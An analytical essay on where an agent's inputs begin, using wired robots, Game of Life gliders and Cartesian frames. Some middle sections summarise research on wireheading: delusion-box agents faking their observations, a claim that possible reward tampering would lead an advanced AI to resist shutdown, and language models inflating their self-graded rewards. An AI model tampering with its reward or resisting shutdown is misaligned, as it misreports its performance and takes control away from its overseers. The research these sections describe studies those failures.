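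Learners with different reinforcement functions can still behave identically. This rule uses only the sign of r, so doubling every value of R would not change what a robot learns. If a technician edits the minus robot's update rule to reverse the sign of r before using it, the two robots match again. This is the relabelling result with reinforcement as the renamed input, and it suggests that the program handles reinforcement as one more sensor reading.

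### Reinforcement as an extra sensor

The straight robot gets the same ordinary inputs as the crossed robot with the light on the opposite side, so neither can tell from them how it is wired. Feeding them R as well removes this symmetry, because E then comes with +1 when the light is ahead and with −1 when it is behind.

A robot that knows R can turn until it receives E and +1, which means the light is ahead. It then turns left, which puts the light on its right. If the next input is R, the robot's wires are straight, and if the input is L, they are crossed.

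A learner doesn't need to draw this conclusion. Each direction of the light gives a different pair of input and reinforcement, so a Q-learner that treats the pair as its state is solving an ordinary Markov decision process. With enough exploration, it will learn to face the light with either wiring.

The test depends on knowing that R isn't reversed. A crossed robot with −R, and the light on the opposite side, receives exactly what a straight robot with R receives, including the reinforcement. From the inside, a robot can find out only whether exactly one of the two, its wires or its reinforcement, is reversed. This limit doesn't matter to a robot that only wants to receive +1, since it can do so in either case, but a robot that wants the light to be ahead might be driving away from it.

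### What the agent wants

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what their utility functions apply to. An environment-based agent assigns utility to states of the environment, such as a machine that wants as many paperclips in the universe as possible. An observation-based agent assigns utility to its observations, such as the essay's "virtual reality bot", which wants to build itself a perfect simulated environment. "Meditation bot", which wants only inner peace, is internal-based, and Twitch-bot, which wants only to twitch, is action-based. Some agents mix these types.

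The robots show which types make the input function matter to what an agent wants:

| Utility depends on | Example | Straight robot needs | Crossed robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| environment | wants the light ahead | light ahead | light ahead |
| observation | wants to receive L | light on the left | light on the right |
| internal state | wants a bit at 1, which the input R sets | light on the right once | light on the left once |
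| action | wants to turn left | nothing in particular | nothing in particular |

If U is a utility function on observations, the agent ranks states of the world by U(I(s)), so its input function I is part of its goal. For an internal-based agent, I matters through the update rule. Crossing an environment-based robot's wires changes which actions it should take on L and R, but not its goal.

According to the essay, many toy agents could count as either environment-based or observation-based because their observation function is one-to-one. The two descriptions differ after rewiring, when an environment-based agent still wants the same states, but an observation-based agent still wants the same signals and therefore different states.

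Kaelbling's R, read as a measure of success, is a utility function over environment states, while Hutter's reward is a utility function over observations. The difference becomes important when an agent can alter its own inputs.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) adds a device called the delusion box between the environment and the agent. Part of each action is a program d, which the box uses to convert the environment's real output into the agent's observation. In the notation used so far, the agent's input becomes d(I(s)), where the agent chooses d. Initially, the box passes everything through unchanged.

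They consider four agents based on AIXI, with no limits on computation. All four have utility functions on histories:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the reward in the latest observation | sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| goal-seeking | observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | shows itself those observations |
| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next input | feeds itself a predictable sequence |
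| knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | doesn't use it consistently |

The agents can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, while not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

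The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If one fake observation is enough and reaching the goal honestly takes five actions, a probability above 2⁻⁴, or 1/16, is sufficient.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains when an observation contradicts some of the environments it considers possible. Observations it wrote itself fit every environment with a delusion box, so it has to look at the real output to choose among those environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to the real world. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems, and the statement about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its true environment.

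The goal-seeking agent uses the box even though its goal is in its own code, so moving reinforcement from the environment into the agent isn't enough to prevent this behaviour. It matters more whether the agent can satisfy its utility function by changing its inputs.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds by defining the utility function on the agent's model of the environment. Wireheading means getting reward by tampering with its source, and is named after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. If an agent wants the light to be ahead of it, and its model places the light behind it, the agent gains nothing by faking an input. The proposal requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and worse problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

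This seems right about the incentive, but a light-seeking robot can have a perfect model and still not know which of its E states has the light ahead.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent with the box can now collect maximum reward for as long as its code survives. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that only tries to preserve its code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give an advanced AI agent a strong reason to prevent people from switching it off.

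### When the reward channel is corrupt

An agent may also receive false rewards without choosing to. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In their model, the agent sees the state of the world exactly, so only the reward it receives can be false. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent receives, C(s, R(s)). They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows everything about the environment.

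Their impossibility theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x).

The agent receives the same rewards in both cases, because C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, R(s)). It therefore acts the same way in both, and it loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other.

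This is the problem of the robot that doesn't know whether its reinforcement is reversed. R can be rescaled so that a light ahead is worth 1, a light at the side 0.5 and a light behind 0. In the mirror-image environment, a light behind is worth 1 and a light ahead 0. A robot that keeps the light ahead has no regret in one environment and a regret of 1 per cycle in the other. Keeping the light at its side limits the regret to 0.5 per cycle in both, and by the theorem no policy can guarantee less.

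Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between true and received reward. The more striking result is that some natural assumptions help very little. Suppose the designer guarantees that certain states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Suppose also that the agent can reach any state, stay there as long as it likes, and find plenty of states with high true reward. An agent that maximises received reward still has nearly the worst possible regret in some environments. The same is true, for almost any prior beliefs, of an agent that treats received reward only as evidence about true reward, because pursuing true reward doesn't help if the evidence can't distinguish between the possibilities.

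The trouble is that the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that reports a high reward for itself. One way round this is "decoupled" feedback, where the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt:

| Feedback | Reports made in state 1 | Reports made in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
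|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | state 1 is worth 0 | state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| decoupled | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | the same | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote must be right. Human evaluations given in a safe laboratory could meet the first condition. Stories about what people value could meet the second, because an agent can hear about a situation from many other places.

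The other way round needs no extra data. Instead of going to the state with the highest received reward, a "quantilising" agent picks at random among all states whose received reward is above a threshold. With the best threshold, and under the assumptions above, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent prefers. The guarantee is weaker when an agent can't stay in one rewarding state, and Everitt and colleagues say their general version is unsuitable for practical use.

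### How much tampering pays

Recent papers give conditions under which controlling the reward channel is optimal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) study a POMDP in which reward depends only on observations. They assume that one action, tampering, produces the maximum reward of 1 in every state, and that honest actions produce at most some r_task below 1. Tampering forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Acting honestly once and optimally afterwards is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r_task for any γ. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related result for an agent that can fix all its future rewards.

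Africa and Ting tested the idea by training two small language models to grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the model still graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, the gap between grade and accuracy on that task fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation, but the model remained overconfident.

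Their proof relies on tampering paying the maximum every time. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, removes that assumption with a reward that comes from the agent's own needs, much like the critic inside an organism. The agent has three needs that grow over time, and its reward on each step is the drop in a total "drive", D:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1).

Over an episode, the rewards from the agent's needs sum to the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 0.75 and no drive is below zero, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 from its needs, even if it has an action that resets them all to zero. Solving the task earns a separate reward. In each of two puzzle worlds, all 200 sampled layouts had a route that solved the task and earned more than 0.75 in total, so giving up on the task was never optimal on those layouts.

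In the first world, agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it. In the second, they solved it in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of 20 with it. The reward function favoured solving the task, so the failures must come from how the agents learned. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents in the first world solved the task in every run.

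## Where do inputs begin when the agent is part of the world?

Water in a bathroom can short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor because the sensor is a physical object in the same room. The robot's light sensors, its wires, and the chips that hold its memory and program are also physical objects in that room. Kaelbling's notation leaves this out because nothing that happens in the world can change her input function I.

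One way to let the wiring change is to count it as part of the state. A state is then a pair (s, w), where s is the direction of the light and w is either "straight" or "crossed". A single input function covers both wirings. When the light is on the left, for example, the function gives L if w is "straight" and R if w is "crossed". If a technician swaps the wires, the transition function changes w, just as it changes s when the robot turns.

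But now the straight and crossed robots have the same input function and differ only in the state of the world around them. A modeller can always keep the input function fixed by putting enough into the state. A difference in how two agents receive inputs then no longer appears as a difference between the agents.

### When the world can change the sensors

In a POMDP, a robot that picks up a camera has to move to a separate copy of the state space, where everything works as before except that the robot's inputs are richer. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, finds this misleading, since only the robot's equipment has changed.

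In Miles's own model, an agent consists of a brain, a set of actions and a set of sensors. Each sensor is a function that computes a perception from the state of the environment, the rewards and the list of agents. On every cycle, the brain receives the perceptions and chooses both an action and a new version of itself. The transition function then produces the next state and the next list of agents, so it can add or remove a sensor, rewrite a brain or delete an agent, and it could turn a crossed robot into a straight robot in one step.

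Miles tested learning agents on a 10-by-10 grid in which some cells modify any agent that enters them. "Whisky" makes an agent choose 90% of its actions at random from then on, and "soap" erases everything it has learned. An ordinary Q-learner can't learn to avoid soap, because soap also erases what it learned about soap. Miles's algorithm creates a copy of the agent, lets the copy try a modification for a fixed period, and accepts the modification only if the copy gets more reward than the original did. It learned to avoid soap and accepted a camera that let it see farther. But it consistently rejected another camera that showed everything within several cells, because the extra detail made its table of values too large to fill in during the trial. A finer sensor can therefore make a learner with limited time do worse, even though it never does so for a designer who is free to choose the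 program.

Letting sensors read other agents also creates a problem. Suppose two agents have one sensor each, and each sensor returns whatever the other one returns. Then nothing determines what either agent receives. Miles acknowledges that the model allows such impossible worlds and leaves excluding them to future work.

The model is only partly embedded, because Miles keeps the agents in a list beside the state and the modeller has to specify every possible sensor in advance. Miles chose this compromise to keep the model compatible with standard learning algorithms.

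### An agent that its environment computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) build up in stages to a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment stores, runs and can rewrite.

Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected total reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. The agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but a real machine running it would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" avoids this problem by considering only policies that a given machine can run in the time available. Both Legg's measure and bounded optimality place the machine that runs the policy outside the environment.

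Orseau and Ring then move the agent's code and memory into the environment. On each step, the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its own next policy. The environment returns an observation and the agent's actual next policy, which may differ from the proposal. The separate observation is now redundant, because the environment can write any observation into the agent's next policy, which includes its memory. An input is then a change that the environment makes to the agent.

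In the last stage, the environment also runs the code. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the environment at time t. The value of a sequence of contents is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ. The function ρ gives the probability that the environment produces those contents next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The most intelligent agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among programs up to a chosen length. The equation has no actions, no observations and no input function.

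Their example uses the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. A good initial block may therefore have to detect and avoid gliders, although nobody has specified any sensors for it.

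After the first step, the line between agent and environment may become unclear or disappear. The agent can drift away from its original cells, and πₜ then merely represents whichever part of the environment the utility function scores. Orseau and Ring ask where the boundary lies but don't answer.

An environment that stores an agent's code can also react to that code. For every reward-seeking agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment could reward the straight robot but not the repaired robot, even though they drive identically, because their programs differ.

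Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI, their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the loop of interaction and makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. The framework also can't be used to ask, for example, which of two sensors is better until someone decides which changes to the agent's code count as sensing.

### A finite patch of a larger world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start from a similar world and give a condition under which ordinary inputs reappear. Their world is an infinite collection of cells, each of which holds one of finitely many symbols, with only finitely many cells not blank. A single transition function updates the whole collection. They call it a universal-local environment if it has two properties:

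- It is computationally universal, so some arrangement of cells can carry out any computation.
- It is uniformly local, so each cell's next symbol depends only on its own symbol and those of a finite set of other cells, by a rule that is the same everywhere.

The Game of Life has both properties. To predict a cell one step ahead, you need its current value and those of its 8 neighbours. To predict it two steps ahead, you also need the values of the next 16 cells out, which makes 24 surrounding cells in total. Lewandowski and colleagues call these surrounding cells the boundary, which generally grows with the number of steps k.

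An embedded automaton occupies three finite sets of cells, one each for input, memory and output. An update rule determines the new memory from the current input and memory, and an output rule determines the output from the same two. These are the rules u and e from Kaelbling's agent with memory, except that here the world's physics implements them.

They prove that if, for some k, the boundary of the memory cells over k steps is exactly the set of input cells, then the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP. The proof relies on locality, which guarantees that the memory k steps from now depends only on the memory and its boundary now. If the boundary is the input cells, nothing else can affect the memory in that time. The POMDP's states are the states of the whole grid, its actions are the contents of the output cells, and its observations are the contents of the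 input cells.

The input function therefore just reads the contents of certain cells, and the designer can't choose those cells freely because the memory cells and k determine them. Where the inputs begin depends partly on how slowly the agent runs. For example, a 3-by-3 block of memory in the Game of Life has 16 input cells if the automaton updates on every step of the world and 40 if it updates on every second step.

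Suppose someone built the straight and crossed robots in such a world, with the same program in the same memory cells and the wires outside those cells. Both robots would have the same input cells and so the same input function. The crossed wires would be part of the surroundings.

Two features of the proposition limit what it explains. First, the POMDP's state includes the automaton itself, whereas Kaelbling's world is everything outside the agent. Second, the state of the grid therefore already determines the action, so asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently requires imagining that someone overwrote the output cells.

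The condition is also easy to satisfy. The definition seems to allow any finite patch of cells, even a blank one, with its boundary as the input and some of its own cells as the output. The proposition explains how a part of the world can have inputs, but not which parts are agents.

Embedding an agent in its world rules out the identity input function that much of the learning literature assumes. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an embedded automaton has finitely many internal states and can't be arbitrarily small, and that the world may take several steps for each step the automaton takes. So in general, the automaton can't observe its world in full detail or as quickly as the world changes.

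### What a glider can tell apart

Surroundings also affect the gliders that threaten the heart. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) worked out every way the cells next to a glider can change it. He was applying the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that a living thing "knows" a situation if the situation changes it without destroying it.

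A glider is a small pattern that recurs every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It alternates between two forms, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each form has four orientations and two mirror images, so there are 16 configurations in all. Beer counts the "off" cells along the glider's edge as part of it, because the pattern can't continue unless they are off.

That leaves 24 cells immediately around the glider, with 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible arrangements. Beer tried all of them on both forms. A total of 16,683,428 destroy the glider whichever form it is in. The other 93,788 let at least one form survive, and he put two arrangements in the same class if they turn the same configuration into the same next configuration (allowing for rotations and reflections). There are six classes:

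| Beer's name | Change of form | Arrangements | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | wedge to rocket | 8,320 | unchanged, as in empty space |
| brown | wedge to rocket | 8,192 | reversed |
| orange | wedge to rocket | 34,816 | reversed |
| blue | wedge to wedge | 21,112 | unchanged |
| gray | rocket to wedge | 15,456 | unchanged, as in empty space |
| green | rocket to rocket | 7,040 | reflected |

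(The numbers add up to 94,936 because 1,148 arrangements are both black and gray.)

These classes are the glider's version of a sensor partition, but they differ from Kaelbling's input function in three ways. The partition depends on the glider's own state: every blue arrangement destroys a rocket, and every green one destroys a wedge. It also leaves out most of the world's states, because most arrangements destroy the glider. Finally, no fixed set of cells acts as the sensors. Of the 24 cells, 11 are irrelevant in a brown transition, but only 2 are irrelevant in a blue one.

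Even the number of classes depends on the point of view. A glider can't detect its own orientation or which mirror image it is, so from the inside only its form can change. Black, brown and orange then merge into one class, which leaves four. Similarly, the light-seeking robots can't detect a change that swaps left and right everywhere.

Gliders can also barely detect one another. Every class except black and gray requires at least two separate groups of "on" cells around the glider, and a single neighbouring glider supplies only one. If two gliders meet in otherwise empty space, each is either destroyed or continues as if the other weren't there.

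A glider isn't an embedded automaton in Lewandowski and colleagues' sense, because their automaton occupies fixed cells and a glider soon leaves any cells assigned to it. Yet a glider is a more natural candidate than a fixed set of cells for a single thing with its own surroundings. To describe it as an agent, the modeller has to let the boundary move.

### Inside or outside the wires

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues treat the boundary as one of four commitments that make up a "reference frame". The others are a choice of causal variables for deciding whether a system is the source of its own actions, a principle for deciding whether it is really pursuing a goal, and a decision about which changes of behaviour count as adapting. Without a principle for identifying goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal. They conclude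 that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

Work on agents as dynamical systems also often treats the boundary between agent and environment as the modeller's choice. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) describes an agent and its environment as two systems that feed inputs to each other and together form one system without inputs. It adds that any partition is possible in principle. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary as part of an experiment's specification, along with the scale of observation and the time horizon.

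The robots show how much depends on this choice. Suppose each robot's sensor unit has two sockets, one live when the left side is brighter and the other when the right side is brighter. Wires run from the sockets to the L and R pins of the chip that holds the program. The boundary can go at the pins, so that the wires belong to the environment, or at the sockets, so that they belong to the agent. Count two agents as the same if they respond to every history of inputs in the same way:

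| Boundary | Straight and crossed robots | Straight and repaired robots |
|---|---|---|
| at the pins, inside the wires | one agent in two environments | two agents in two environments |
| at the sockets, outside the wires | two agents in one environment | one agent in one environment |

If we draw the boundary at the sockets, the straight and crossed robots have the same input function. A live left socket makes the straight robot turn left and the crossed robot turn right, so the agents now differ in their behaviour B. The crossed wires can therefore be described as a difference in the environment, in the input function (as in Kaelbling's notation) or in the behaviour, depending on where we draw the boundary, but each robot moves the same way whichever description we use.

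### Can the dynamics pick the boundary?

The choice of boundary would matter less if a system's behavior over time determined which boundary is right. Researchers have tried in several ways to show that it does.

The best-known candidate is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about one side by examining the other. Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, a theory of how things keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), most work on that theory assumes the blanket is given. The paper instead presents algorithms for finding blankets, including ones that change over time, as a glider's would have to.

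Screening off doesn't settle where the robots' inputs begin. The signal passes from the sensor unit to the sockets, along the wires to the pins, and on to the program. If you know which socket or which pin is live, knowing the light's direction doesn't help you predict what the program will receive. Every link in the chain screens off what comes before it from what comes after, so both boundaries meet the criterion.

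In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) treats the choice of boundary as an optimisation problem. He identifies the agent with the minimal boundary that maximises two efficiencies: the goal-directed work done per unit of information that the agent irreversibly processes, and the goal-directed work done per unit of information that it preserves internally.

This might settle the robots' case. An ideal pair of crossed wires swaps two signals without losing any information, so including the wires in the agent would add neither goal-directed work nor irreversible processing. Because the agent must be "minimal", the wires would then fall outside it, and the straight and crossed robots would be one agent in two environments. But this is a tie-break, and it would also exclude many ordinary sensors that people count as part of a robot. Fagan describes the efficiencies as relative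 to scale and boundary, and the modeller must specify which work counts as directed at the goal.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines an agent as a package that maintains itself and whose actions make a difference outside it. He measures this difference by "empowerment", the greatest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry about what happens outside. In one of his control cases, an external schedule drives events. If the modeller misplaces the agent's boundary and counts the schedule as the agent's choice, the measured empowerment is 1 bit, whereas the correct model gives 0.

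Tsiokos starts with the inside, boundary and outside already separated, and says that all his measures depend on the chosen variables, time horizons and maintenance policy. Empowerment also can't distinguish the robots, because it is calculated over action sequences fixed in advance and so doesn't depend on sensors. If the outside variable is the direction of the light, both robots have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment over one step and 2 bits over two.

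*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) instead draws the boundary between levels of description. It treats the agent's body and the environment as one continuous system and places the agent's own dynamics at a higher, discrete level, so sensors and motors fall on the same side of the boundary as the room. If the robots' program is the higher level, the robots have the same dynamics at that level and differ only below it. But someone still has to choose which higher-level description to use.

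The most complete derivation is for the glider, which Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) describe in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* as a network of 352 local processes. Each process turns a cell on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. The network's 5,912 links record how the result of one process helps to trigger another, and an algorithm reassembles the glider's shape from these links alone. The network also yields the same pattern of survivable interactions that Beer had found by trying every arrangement of neighbours.

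Here the glider's boundary is successfully derived from its dynamics. Beer and colleagues also find that the variables its survival depends on change from one transition to the next and include cells in the environment, so even a derived boundary doesn't come with a fixed list of inputs. The derivation also starts from a pattern that people had already recognised as a glider, and it works because the glider's parts keep producing one another. A robot's wires don't produce its program or its sensors, so the method can't determine which side of the boundary they belong on.

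Dynamics can rule out bad boundaries, such as one that counts an external schedule as an agent's choice. They can do more for self-maintaining patterns like gliders, but for machines like the two robots, the choice among the remaining boundaries seems to be up to the modeller.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

A model can also keep the usual boundary and change what the agent has beliefs about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines a "universe" as a single probability distribution over the alternating sequence of an agent's actions and percepts (its observations and rewards). A universe λ has two parts: the probability of the agent's next action given the history, and the probability of the next percept given the history and that action.

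The agent starts with a weight for each universe it considers possible, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every percept and every action it takes. A standard Bayesian agent updates only on percepts, because it treats its actions as choices that carry no information about the environment. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant of AIXI, predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about them separate from its beliefs about the environment.

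For an agent with beliefs about universes, its own action works much like an input. Suppose two factories supply equal numbers of light-seeking robots. Factory A uses straight wires and a program that turns left on a first input of E with probability 0.9. Factory B uses crossed wires and a program that turns left on it with probability 0.1. A robot that knows all this, but not which factory it came from, receives E and turns left. The probability that its wires are straight rises from 0.5 to

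0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The extra information comes entirely from the assumed link between programs and wires, since no new signal has arrived from the room. It is therefore only as reliable as that assumption. The standard Bayesian robot would still assign a probability of 0.5, and further readings of the light's direction might never help it.

Such links are common, because agents often share a design or a training process. The paper uses them to explain how two copies of one AI system could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copies could cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

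This relies on evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The same reasoning could lead a factory robot to turn left because turning left is a sign that the wires are straight, although turning can't uncross them. The paper considers causal decision theory as an alternative, in which the agent updates its beliefs about universes only on percepts. It favors the evidential version partly because that version allows cooperation, and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

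A universe can describe how the agent learns and contain other agents that predict what it will do. But the sets of possible actions and percepts stay fixed, and actions and percepts always alternate. If a light on the right of a straight robot and a light on the left of a crossed robot both produce R, they add the same symbol to the history. The agent can be uncertain about everything that produced that symbol, including its own program, but not about which events count as its inputs.

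## Can observation be defined without an input channel?

An agent that predicts its own actions still needs someone to list its possible percepts in advance. One way to avoid the list is to infer what the agent observes from what it could choose to do. If you can take an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains, you must be getting information about the rain somehow, and nobody needs to specify whether it comes through a window or a radio.

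### Options instead of inputs

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) generalises the tables that decision theorists use to set out a choice. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states for its environment, and a table that gives the possible world resulting from each option in each state. A "possible world" here is an account of how things turn out, in as much detail as the modeller wants, and not Kaelbling's triple (S, A, W). An option can be a whole policy. The frame contains no inputs, memory or clock. The modeller can divide the same possible worlds between agent and environment in many ways, as with any boundary between the two.

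Here is a frame for someone going out for the day:

| Option | If it rains | If it's sunny |
|---|---|---|
| take | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| take only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| take only if it's sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of possible worlds, such as those in which it rains. Under the definition in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020), an agent observes whether an event holds if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first whenever the event holds and the same result as the second whenever it doesn't.

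An agent whose only options are "take" and "leave" doesn't observe whether it rains, because it can't take in the rain and leave in the sun. It observes only trivial events, which hold in every possible world or in none. An agent with all four options does observe whether it rains, because combining the rain outcome from one row of the table with the sun outcome from another always gives a row in the table.

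The definition is strict enough to exclude an agent that has every option except "take the umbrella only if it's sunny". This agent can do what most people want from a weather forecast, but it can't do the opposite, so it doesn't count as observing rain. At the other extreme, an agent with only one option observes everything, because it would do the same thing whichever fact its choice depended on. Someone who has irrevocably decided to take the umbrella therefore observes the weather, and also unrelated facts such as the football results. So an agent can observe more by losing options and less by gaining them, which is very different from the ordinary meaning of "observe".

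An agent also can't observe anything that it affects. Suppose that in some state of the environment, option a would make an event hold and option b would prevent it. To observe the event, the agent would need an option that acts like b if the event holds and like a if it doesn't. No such option can exist, because if the event held, the option would have acted like b and prevented it, and if the event didn't hold, the option would have acted like a and made it hold. An agent controls an event if it has one option that guarantees the event and another that rules it out. Garrabrant proves that no event is both observable and controllable, unless the environment has no possible states.

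This is a problem for any agent that acts more than once. If the options are programs that run for two cycles, the direction of the light on the second cycle depends on which way the robot turned on the first, so the robot doesn't count as observing it. To get the ordinary verdict that it does, the modeller has to treat the first action as part of the environment and look at the choices that remain. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalising.

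### What happens to sensors

The straight and crossed robots both run a fixed program, so each has only one option and trivially observes everything. Their sensors matter only if the options include other programs. Suppose each robot acts once, its designer can choose any program without memory, and the possible worlds record the direction of the light and the robot's action.

With three inputs and three actions, there are 3³ = 27 programs. If the robot's sensor wires are cut, it always receives E, and many programs differ only in how they would respond to inputs it never receives. Merging the programs that always give the same results leaves three options.

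| Sensor | Different options after merging | Observable events |
|---|---|---|
| wires cut | 3 | 2 |
| ahead detector | 9 | 4 |
| straight | 27 | 8 |
| crossed | 27 | 8 |
| four-way | 81 | 16 |

The frame represents the difference in sensors as a difference in what the robot can do. The straight robot's eight observable events are the same as the eight distinctions that Ay and Löhr's method gives for its sensors. This match is reassuring because the frame's definition doesn't include a sensor partition.

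The crossed robot has the same options as the straight robot, because each can do whatever the other can by exchanging the entries for L and R.

### When two frames count as the same

Garrabrant and colleagues have a general test for this, called biextensional equivalence. Two frames are equivalent if their tables match after duplicate rows and columns are removed, leaving one copy of each. The rows and columns can have different names, but the names of the possible worlds must match. Garrabrant proves that equivalent frames have the same observable events.

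If the designer is free to choose the program, sensors with the same partition always come out equivalent. Sensors with different partitions can come out equivalent too:

- They may differ only in states that never occur. If the light never starts behind the robot, the straight sensor and the four-way sensor give the same 27 options.
- They may differ only where the agent can't change anything. Add a column to the umbrella table for a meteor that destroys the town whatever anybody carries. A sensor that detects meteors and one that mistakes them for rain then give equivalent frames. (Both agents also "observe" whether the meteor strikes, since every option has the same result if it does.)

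Behavioural equivalence of automata compares what machines do, while this test compares what agents could do. The verdict also depends on what the modeller writes into the possible worlds. Suppose each robot has a memory cell that stores its latest input:

| Possible worlds record | Straight and crossed, both with the three-line program | Straight and crossed, with any program |
|---|---|---|
| the action | equivalent | equivalent |
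| the light's direction and the action | different | equivalent |
| the light's direction, the action and the memory cell | different | different |

The first row describes someone who has a log of actions but can't see the room. In the second row, an observer in the room can tell the robots apart, but a designer who can edit the program treats their sensors as interchangeable. In the third row, one robot stores L when a light is on the left and the other stores R, whichever program they run.

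A Cartesian frame has no place for a memory or an update rule. So it can express the question about agents with the same internal state only if the modeller puts the memory into the possible worlds, restricts the comparison to robots that start with the same memory contents, and checks separately that they store their inputs by the same rule.

Merging columns also discards their probabilities. Suppose the possible worlds record only where the light is after one action. With the three-line program, the four starting directions lead to "ahead, ahead, behind, ahead" for the straight robot and "ahead, behind, behind, behind" for the crossed one. Deleting duplicates reduces both tables to "ahead, behind", so the frames are equivalent. But if all four directions are equally likely, the straight robot ends up facing the light three times as often as the crossed one. Garrabrant and colleagues list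 adding probabilities as future work, and this looks like the most important gap for comparing sensors.

### Looking out of the window

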